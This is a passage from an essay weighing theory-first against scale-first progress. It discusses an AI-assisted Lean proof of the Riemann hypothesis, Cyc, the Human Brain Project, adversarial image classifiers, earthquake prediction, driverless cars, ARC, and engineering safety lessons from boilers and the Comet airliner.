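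On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In this weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1, but they don't have to lie on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had long expected even this to require new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

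### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge's timeline starts on the same day, with a piece of OpenAI's work that he recognised as a form of Sergei Stepanov's older method. It ends on 16 November, when he and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis and of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. By his account, he saw that two quite different ideas could work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then took over much of the technical work and "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

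Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, "seems to have required the expertise of the human guiding it". OpenAI had obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about what a specialist and an AI can do together, not about what an AI would have done alone.

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code, without a paper. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the code as 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

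### Weil's theory and Stepanov's shortcut

Stepanov's method dates from 1969 and applies to equations in a finite number system. Take arithmetic modulo 13, in which numbers start again from 0 after 12, as on a clock with 13 hours. The equation

y² = x³ − x

has seven solutions there. For example, x = 5 gives 120, which is the same as 3 on this clock, and both y = 4 and y = 9 have a square of 3. For any prime p above 3, the number of solutions to this equation differs from p by at most 2√p. With p = 13, that means between 5.8 and 20.2. An equation like this has a zeta function of its own, and the limit of 2√p holds because the zeros of that function have a real part of 1/2.

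Helmut Hasse proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for cubic equations over finite fields in the 1930s. André Weil proved it for all curves over finite fields in the 1940s, but he had to write a book rebuilding the foundations of algebraic geometry to do it. The problem therefore seemed to need a new theory.

Two decades later Stepanov proved many of the same cases with little more than the algebra of polynomials. Enrico Bombieri soon extended the method to all curves. The method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3.

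1. Construct a polynomial that vanishes at least M times at every solution of the equation.
2. A polynomial of degree D can vanish at most D times in total. If there are N solutions, then N × M ≤ D, so N is at most D/M.
3. Choose the polynomial so that D/M is only slightly larger than p.

If a polynomial of degree 200 vanishes ten times at each solution, for instance, there can't be more than 20 solutions.

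This gives only an upper limit. The lower limit for the example comes from comparing the equation with 2y² = x³ − x. For each of the 13 values of x, the two equations have exactly two solutions between them, so they have 26 in total. The second can't have more than 20.2, so the first must have at least 5.8. The first actually has 7 and the second has 19.

Weil's theory solved the problem but turned out not to be necessary for it. The theory was still useful because it led Weil to conjecture a similar law for equations in many variables, which Pierre Deligne proved in 1974 using a much larger theory built by Alexander Grothendieck. Nobody has found an elementary proof of the many-variable law.

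### How the proof works

Stepanov's method doesn't transfer directly to the ordinary primes, because whole numbers have nothing that corresponds to multiplicity. Differentiating a polynomial shows whether it vanishes twice at a point, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 7.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift takes an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, and produces another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain takes the place of one more order of vanishing. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing this length and expected it to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

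*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into an upper limit on a sum over primes, a step that uses this limit to exclude zeros to the right of the line, and a reflection that excludes zeros to the left. In its simplest form, the sum is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The last two terms remove the smooth growth of the sum and leave its irregularities. At y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute. The sum comes to 9.11, and G is 1.86.

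G stays close to log 2π, or 1.84, plus a wave for each zero of the zeta function. A zero with real part b produces a wave whose height grows as y^b. If every zero is on the line, the waves together cannot exceed about 0.046√y. At y = 10 that limit is 0.15, and the actual difference between G and log 2π is 0.02. A single zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave that grows as y^0.6 and eventually far exceeds √y.

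The hard part of the proof shows that this can't happen, by putting a ceiling on the sum:

G(y) ≤ y^(1/2 + 9ε)

Here ε can be as small as one likes. The ceiling holds only throughout certain windows that run from Y to Y^(3/2), but there are such windows with Y as large as one likes. The proof bounds a combination of G and similar sums for related functions, rather than G itself. The weights in this combination are all positive, so the contributions of a zero can't cancel out.

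An upper bound is enough, without a lower bound, because a wave that falls has to rise again. The windows are long enough for this to happen many times. The wave from the lowest zero repeats whenever y grows by a factor of 1.56, so a window from 100 million to a trillion contains about 20 repeats. Infinitely many waves overlap, so the proof separates them with the Mellin transform, a standard tool that turns each zero into a point where a function becomes infinite. The upper bound rules out any such point to the right of the line.

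The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so a zero with a real part of 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. Since there are no zeros to the right of the line, there are none to the left either. Mathematicians have long understood these last two steps, and the only difficulty is in establishing the ceiling.

### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody could referee such a proof by reading it. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean (Leo Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answered all four.

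| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. |
| Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one? | Yes, according to two independent comparison tools. |
| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers by different programmers accepted it. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. |

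They declared "full confidence" in the result. The exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, but checking it took surprisingly little computation. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker finished in 28 minutes on a large machine, and another took less than four minutes.

Torres also describes a second proposed proof that appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

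The guarantee claim therefore fails for the Riemann hypothesis. People can be sure that the result holds for all of the infinitely many zeros, although they can't yet explain why. Their assurance comes from the theory of logic on which Lean relies, not from a theory of the primes.

### Did the proof need a new theory?

Zador, a neuroscientist, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares the search for it to Deep Blue's search for chess moves. An AI that has read the literature of every field can search all of them at once for a proof. To test this, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The five were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's result on fluid flow (described below), and three proofs found by people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent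 of 12 fields, the most of the five. It also had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that a program produced the map. A similar project, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that its automatic labels agreed with a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time. More importantly, Zador's method had to put every step into one of 35 existing fields, so the map couldn't have shown a new kind of mathematics even if the proof had contained one.

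Alpöge puts more weight on new ideas. He described one of the two ideas in his toy setting as "already new and shocking", and the long chain of theta lifts also seems to be new. But he was just as struck that the proof used far more existing mathematics than he had imagined as a student. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of proved and conjectured links between number theory and automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Theta lifts grew out of Weil's work in the 1960s.

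These accounts are compatible. The proof has new ideas, but nobody has yet found a new unifying theory in it. The proof depends on old theory even more heavily than AlphaFold did. AlphaFold's designers could remove some of the built-in geometry and lose little, but the upper bound on the prime sum has no known proof without the theory of automorphic forms.

In March Tao had allowed for a new connection between existing areas as an alternative to new mathematics, and that is a fair description of what Alpöge and Claude found. His October prediction was wrong, even though Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model that may have been better than anything Tao had seen. When people say something is beyond current AI, they don't usually mean that a better model of the same kind could do it five weeks later, and the use of a better model doesn't make the date of 2050 correct.

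Mathematicians may still discover a theory when they analyze the proof. For example, long chains of lifts might be the natural counterpart of multiplicity for a much wider class of problems. Zador would then be wrong about the mathematics, but the theory-first claim would still be false, because the theory would have come after the proof, just as Carnot's came after the steam engine.

### Navier–Stokes

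Another of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. It asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can reach infinite speed if an outside force pushes the fluid. According to *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), about 10,000 copies of an internal model worked at the same time, in groups that tried different versions of the problem, and reached a solution in 88 hours. Translating the solution into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

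On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof for a fluid with no outside force. Tao described their strategy as one that people in the field had expected to work. It uses a symmetry of the equations. If a flow obeys them, so does a copy at half the size that moves twice as fast and goes through its motions in a quarter of the time. Now suppose that a flow keeps turning into such a copy of itself. If the first stage lasts one second, the next lasts a quarter of a second, the one after that a sixteenth, and all the infinitely many stages are over in

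1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

The speed doubles at each stage, so it becomes infinite at that moment. The plan is to have a computer find a flow that almost does this, then prove that an exact one exists nearby. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had used a similar approach in 2022 for a frictionless fluid in a container, and Buckmaster had spent years searching for such flows with neural networks.

Navier–Stokes is thus a weaker test of the theory-first claim than the Riemann hypothesis, because experts already had a plan but lacked the labour to carry it out. How much of OpenAI's result came from other people is also disputed. Buckmaster has questioned whether private work that he and Alpöge did with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, informed the company's proof.

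Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the September result did not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof correctly explains why.

### A proof that nobody can explain yet

Zador reports that many mathematicians have called AI proofs of this kind sterile because they settle a question without giving anyone new understanding. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Three days after its release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish. Experts who read Alpöge's outline couldn't follow it, and one told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

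The critics have a practical reason to object. Mathematicians usually value a proof for the methods it adds, as Weil's proof added a new kind of geometry, and people can't use a method they can't follow. Zador thinks people feel they understand something when they have a theory small enough to run in their heads, such as Newton's account of the Moon and the apple. A proof of 17 million lines is far too large for that.

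Much of the hypothesis's value, however, doesn't depend on understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume that it, or a generalisation of it, is true. Those that assume only the versions Alpöge and Claude proved are now theorems.

The proof is also becoming easier to work with. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, along with a more readable version of 300,000 lines. The 76,000-line proof passed every check that Rubinstein ran on it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof in Cambridge by the number theorist Jack Thorne (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Human experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann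 proof within two weeks, which is encouraging, but the Riemann proof is far longer, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years.

Versions of the proof written for people have so far not fully proved the upper limit on the prime sum. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit, but it reduces the limit to 13 further statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation and also leaves out the proof of the limit. People can now follow why the limit forces the zeros onto the critical line, but they still have to rely on Lean for the limit itself.

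## Problems that scaling did not solve, or solved late

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis years before most forecasters expected. Other problems were solved later than expected or remain unsolved, and these are the main evidence against the view that general methods with more computation outperform other approaches.

| Problem | What someone expected | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
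| Common sense from hand-written rules (Cyc) | A system that learns for itself from the mid-1990s | About 30 million rules, no general competence | Failed |
| Simulating a human brain | Possible within ten years of 2009 | The project ended in 2023 without one | Failed |
| Image classifiers that resist small, deliberate changes | No agreed date | 74% on a simple test in 2024, and no clear advance since | Undecided |
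| Predicting earthquakes | Reliable predictions by about 1985 | Far better records, no reliable predictions | Undecided |
| Driverless cars | Open to the public by 2017 | Public service in one city from 2020, several more since | Late |
| ARC puzzles | Larger language models would not be enough | AI solved most of the first set in December 2024 | Late |

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense. His project, Cyc, employed people to enter facts too obvious for any book to state, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that there was no shortcut, because a program can't learn much from text until it understands the text, and can't understand it without already knowing a great deal. His examples included the pen that might be a playpen and a sentence about demonstrators much like the Winograd challenge's. He wrote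 that statistics do not resolve such ambiguities. He planned to have a million rules written by hand, which he thought would be enough for Cyc to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s.

Lenat and Guha's midterm report, *CYC* (1990), argued that the project might finish within five years. By 1995 Cyc had its million rules, after 100 person-years of work, but it had not started to teach itself. By 2001 the target had moved, and Lenat expected 100 million assertions by 2007. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. After the project turned to business customers, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). It inferred from an organisational chart that two people had once sat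 next to each other, and therefore that they knew each other. But staff still had to interview experts for each new customer.

Adding rules failed to produce general competence for several reasons, one of which was that rules have exceptions. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach's example, "Cats have four legs", which is false of some cats. Lenat's team treated most rules as true by default and sorted them into contexts. By 2010 Cyc had over 20,000 contexts, and a trained person could spend several minutes choosing the right one for a new rule.

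Reasoning also became harder as the rules multiplied. If ten rules could apply at each step, there would be 100,000 possible chains of five steps. With a hundred, there would be ten billion. A general logic program was too slow, so the team wrote more than a thousand specialised ones, which took still more labour. The team also did not test Cyc on public benchmarks, and the number of rules measured only effort, so they had no score they could use to decide which rules to write next.

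Lenat's team built Cyc by writing many small theories that covered the common cases, and deliberately avoided looking for one general account of time or causality. Cyc was therefore an incremental method that scaled human labour. Its failure refutes the idea that enough steady work on any sensible plan will succeed, but is consistent with Sutton's prediction that progress from building in knowledge by hand will stall.

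Lenat was right that a capable system needs a vast amount of knowledge, and Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, "wholeheartedly" agreed with him. But Lenat also wrote that methods for learning and for understanding language "would probably never scale up", and those methods eventually supplied the knowledge. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". That judgment benefits from hindsight, because in 1984 programs built from hand-written rules were making money and neural networks were not. Anyone choosing by results would probably have chosen rules too. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make that approach work.

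### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that a team could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2013 the European Union backed his Human Brain Project, which it expected to cost about €1 billion over a decade. Markram planned to gather data on cells and their connections, fill the gaps with statistical rules, and run the resulting model on a supercomputer. He expected the simulation to lead to an understanding of the brain.

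In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. Much of the letter was about the project's narrow aims and management, but many critics also thought it was trying to simulate the brain before it had the theory to do so. Peter Dayan, a theorist at University College London, called the aim of a large-scale simulation "radically premature". A simulated brain has an enormous number of parameters, and experimenters have measured very few of them. Without a theory of what a circuit computes, a modeller can't tell which details matter, or whether the simulation is working properly. Biologists had published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but in 2014 they still couldn't derive the worm's behaviour from it.

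The Human Brain Project replaced its leadership in 2015 and gave up simulating the human brain as its central goal. That year Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform, two computers with brain-like circuits, and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing to guide epilepsy operations.

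It's hard to say whether a lack of theory held the project back, because it was also short of data and computing power. Later work on flies suggests that data may matter more than the critics thought. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues took a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, and gave every neuron the same simple equation. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones make the fly feed. Shiu's team had no theory of the fly's brain as a whole, but they had a nearly complete map and could check their predictions on live flies, whereas Markram had no such map of the human brain and couldn't run such checks on people.

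### Image classifiers that small changes can fool

For more than a decade, researchers have known that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a neural network misidentify it, though a person sees no difference. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as horses and ships, and allows each pixel to change by about 3% of its range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network that gets 95% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter each training picture in the most misleading way they can find and train the network on the result. Networks trained this way reached 44% accuracy on altered pictures in 2018 and 71% in 2023.

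Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the problem was just a lack of scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures. They fitted the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models, with extra terms for picture quality. According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They set a new record of 73.71% by balancing model size and data better and using more computation.

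The same formula predicted that accuracy would keep rising slowly and then level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, up to a billion times as many as the record-setting network needed. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the day would need roughly 3,000 years to perform them.

Three members of the team tested themselves on the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and on average got about 64% right. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. Without those, the network scores 79% and people about 96%. Part of the network's apparent failure therefore came from labels that no longer fitted the pictures. However,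 three team members are a very small sample, and the changes were designed to fool a network rather than people.

There has been little progress on the score since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 network as first on CIFAR-10. Defended networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks and found that even the most robust were 4 to 21 percentage points worse. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models on a broader range of changes to images. Ten times more training data cut the success rate of attacks by only about 3%, while a model ten times larger cut it by about 13%.

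*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the pictures that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to us. These pictures form a region that nearly fills the space, so any picture of a dog is very close to one that the network classifies as a cat. The explanation predicts that networks with smaller regions will be harder to fool, and this held across 18 networks, though even the most robust had regions far larger than the human ones. The theory has not yet produced a way to prevent the failure.

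Networks that resist small changes to a picture may still classify pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, the rate expected by chance, while the majority view of other people matched those choices about 86% of the time. Choosing pictures that split two networks is bound to lower the score of at least one of them, but 17 further models, tested on pictures made to split other networks, also agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

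### Earthquakes

An earthquake prediction has to specify a time, place and size narrowly enough that it could be wrong. In 1975 the geophysicist Frank Press wrote that well-funded countries could achieve reliable predictions in a decade. The best test came at Parkfield in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The pattern rested on six data points, as Bode's rule for the planets had. The average gap of 22 years pointed to 1988, and the US Geological Survey put the chance of another earthquake by 1993 at 95%. Scientists installed many instruments in the area. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning.

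Seismologists now have far more data. In 2019 Zachary Ross and colleagues searched ten years of recordings from Southern California for faint signals resembling those of known earthquakes. They found 1.8 million earthquakes, ten times as many as in the standard catalogue. Neural networks also detect the arrival of seismic waves about as well as human analysts.

Predictions have not improved as much. In 2018 a neural network with about 13,000 parameters beat a standard physical rule at forecasting where aftershocks would occur. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo did equally well with a two-parameter formula. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined satellite positioning records from 90 large earthquakes and reported that faults seem to start slipping about two hours beforehand. The signal disappeared when two other geophysicists removed noise shared by neighbouring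 stations. The same year, researchers at the University of Texas reported a seven-month trial in China in which their program predicted 14 earthquakes a week ahead, missed one and gave eight false alarms. But a prediction counted as correct if it was within about 200 miles, and in an active region some predictions that loose would be right by chance.

Forecasters can estimate probabilities, mostly with old statistics. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly as

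K/(t + c)^p

where t is the time since the main earthquake, K and c are constants and p is close to 1, so the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one. In 2024 Samuel Stockman and colleagues found that none of the neural models they tested beat the standard forecasting model built on this law.

Theory may not help with earthquake prediction either. Robert Geller and colleagues argued in 1997 that whether a small earthquake grows into a large one depends on fine details of the fault that nobody can measure. If they are right, the kind of prediction people wanted is impossible, and the failure to achieve it isn't evidence about whether theory or scale works better.

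### Driverless cars

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car.

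One reason for the delay is that the most important score arrives very slowly. American roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than that. If r is the death rate per mile, the distance is

ln(20)/r = 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

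Developers could not wait that long between improvements, so they used substitutes, such as simulated crashes and how often a safety driver had to take over. In California, Waymo reported one takeover about every 1,200 miles in 2015 and every 30,000 in 2020.

Self-driving cars needed no unifying theory of driving, so they are a success for incremental methods, though less clearly for Sutton's general methods. Waymo's cars rely on learned networks, but also on laser scanners, detailed maps and staff who can advise a car that gets stuck. In 2025 Waymo researchers found that larger networks trained on more driving data predicted traffic better, following a scaling law, so the cars may come to rely more on learning.

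### ARC

François Chollet, then at Google, published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet argued that larger language models wouldn't master them because such models mainly reuse patterns from their training. He expected progress to come from combining learning with a search for programs.

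For five years the scores supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 got about 0% in 2020, and the much larger models that followed reached only 5% by 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called it a surprising and important advance. In March 2025 he and his colleagues released a harder set, on which o3 got about 3%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on that set. A third version, released in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions, and the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Because scores on the second set rose so quickly, a low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

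OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it tried each puzzle many times, 6 at the lower setting and 1,024 at the higher. Earlier in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt scored about 50% on a public set of puzzles by having GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each one. Both approaches used search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommended. Chollet was right that making models larger was not enough, but the solution needed no theory of abstraction. It didn't need a large model either, since in 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the first set by repeatedly revising its answer.

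### Testing the reply that there was not enough scale

A supporter of scaling can answer any of these failures, sometimes correctly, by saying that there wasn't enough data, computation or labour yet. Someone who wrote off driverless cars in 2018, or ARC in mid-2024, had good evidence but turned out to be wrong. But Lenat gave the same answer about Cyc for decades. Missed deadlines don't show when the answer is correct, since Musk missed his for driverless cars as regularly as Lenat missed his for Cyc.

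The reply becomes testable if its supporters commit themselves in advance to four things:

1. the score they will use, and the value that counts as success;
2. what they will scale up, and which changes would make it a different method;
3. a curve fitted to existing systems, with a prediction for the next, larger one;
4. a result that would change their minds, such as a curve that levels off below the target.

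If ARC scores had kept rising by five points every four years, they would have reached 85% in about 2088. It would have been badly wrong to expect larger models alone to succeed on ARC, but right to expect success from general methods that use more computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues came closest to meeting all four conditions. They concluded that more scale would help, but only up to a limit and at a cost nobody would pay. That cost may become affordable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, which is a fifth of what Bartoldson and colleagues said CIFAR-10 would take. Spending that much to recognise tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing would still be absurd, so the case for a better method doesn't depend on scaling being impossible.

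Cyc met the first condition only loosely. When a million rules didn't start the promised learning, Lenat had no trend showing that 100 million would. In earthquake research, recording ten times as many earthquakes has brought no measurable gain in short-term prediction, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

The opposite explanation, that the theory was missing, can also be given for any failure unless its proponents say what the theory would have to predict and how much data would be enough without it. Many critics of the Human Brain Project gave this explanation, and the project's failure seems to support them, but the same condition applies to them.

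## Safety and security: learning from theory and learning from accidents

When a Go program fails, it loses a game, but when a boiler, aircraft or cipher fails, people can die or secrets can be exposed. The people who design them work mainly to prevent failures, as alignment researchers do. Some of these fields learned from accidents how to prevent failures, while others relied on theory because they could not tolerate the accidents.

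### Steam boilers

Engineers built high-pressure boilers before they understood them well, and for decades they improved them mainly by studying accidents, according to Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022). In 1880 alone, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to an insurance company's records reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in March 1881.

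Boiler makers did have a simple theory of strength. In a cylinder of radius r with walls of thickness t, steam at pressure p puts the metal under a stress of

pr/t

Steam at ten times atmospheric pressure puts a stress of about 75 megapascals on the steel plates of a boiler 1.5 metres across, if the plates are 10 millimetres thick. Boiler steel breaks at about 380 megapascals, so by this calculation the boiler is five times as strong as it needs to be. Real boilers burst anyway, because rust thinned the plates, rows of rivet holes weakened the joints, or an attendant let the water run low and the metal overheated. People learned about these causes from explosions, and Edward Marten, the chief engineer of an English boiler insurer, published *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* in 1872 to help them do so.

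In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the public outcry led to a state law, according to Design World. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drafted the rules and published a national code in 1914. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. The code required designers to keep the calculated stress below a fifth of the metal's breaking strength, a safety factor of five, to allow for what the formula left out. As steel, welding and inspection improved, ASME lowered the factor in stages to 3.5.

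Deaths fell enormously. SafetyNow's *Boiler Safety Stats and Facts* reports 127 deaths in 23,338 accidents, half of them involving pressure vessels that aren't boilers. The National Board, the North American inspectors' organisation, recorded 2,612 incidents in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, most of them far less serious than an explosion. If both sources cover the same kind of event, the 127 deaths occurred over about ten years, or 13 a year. Adjusted for population, that is about a hundredth of the 1880 rate. The code wasn't the only cause, since factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors.

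Boilers, like the steam engines they powered, are a counterexample to the success claim. But they support the first-attempt claim, because engineers learned what the simple formula had missed only after thousands of explosions.

### The Comet

An airliner's cabin is also a pressure vessel, and the cabin of the de Havilland Comet, which in 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers, failed under pressure. Three Comets broke up in the air within a year of each other, killing 99 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes how de Havilland was misled by its own tests.

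The rules required a cabin to survive 1.33 times its working pressure, but De Havilland tested a prototype to twice its working pressure. In 1953, with Comets already in service, regulators began to ask for tests of metal fatigue, the cracking that repeated loads cause. De Havilland put the same prototype through another 16,000 cycles of pressure, each simulating one flight, before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company planned to use each Comet for only 10,000 flights, so the result looked reassuring.

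The earlier test had made the later one unreliable, because doubling the pressure had permanently changed the metal at the corners of the squarish windows, where stress concentrates, making it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had never been put under that pressure. The one that crashed near Elba in January 1954 had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one that crashed near Naples in April had made 900.

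After the Elba crash, de Havilland modified the fleet to deal with every cause its engineers could think of. These included engine fires and fatigue in the wings, but not fatigue in the cabin. The Comets returned to service on 23 March, and the Naples crash happened 16 days later. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into its cabin. They used water because it compresses far less than air, so a rupture would not blow the evidence apart. The cabin split at a window corner after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, counting those it had made in service. The search teams now knew which piece of the Elba wreck to look for. They found it within hours, and it had clear signs of fatigue.

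The Comet supports the guarantee claim. De Havilland had a good test result but didn't understand fatigue well enough to tell that the result didn't apply to the aircraft it was selling. In 1956 British regulators began to require that fatigue tests use a cabin that hadn't been used for strength tests.

### The fall in airline deaths

The airlines' later record is the best evidence that learning from accidents works. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk of death for a passenger boarding a flight anywhere in the world.

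| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

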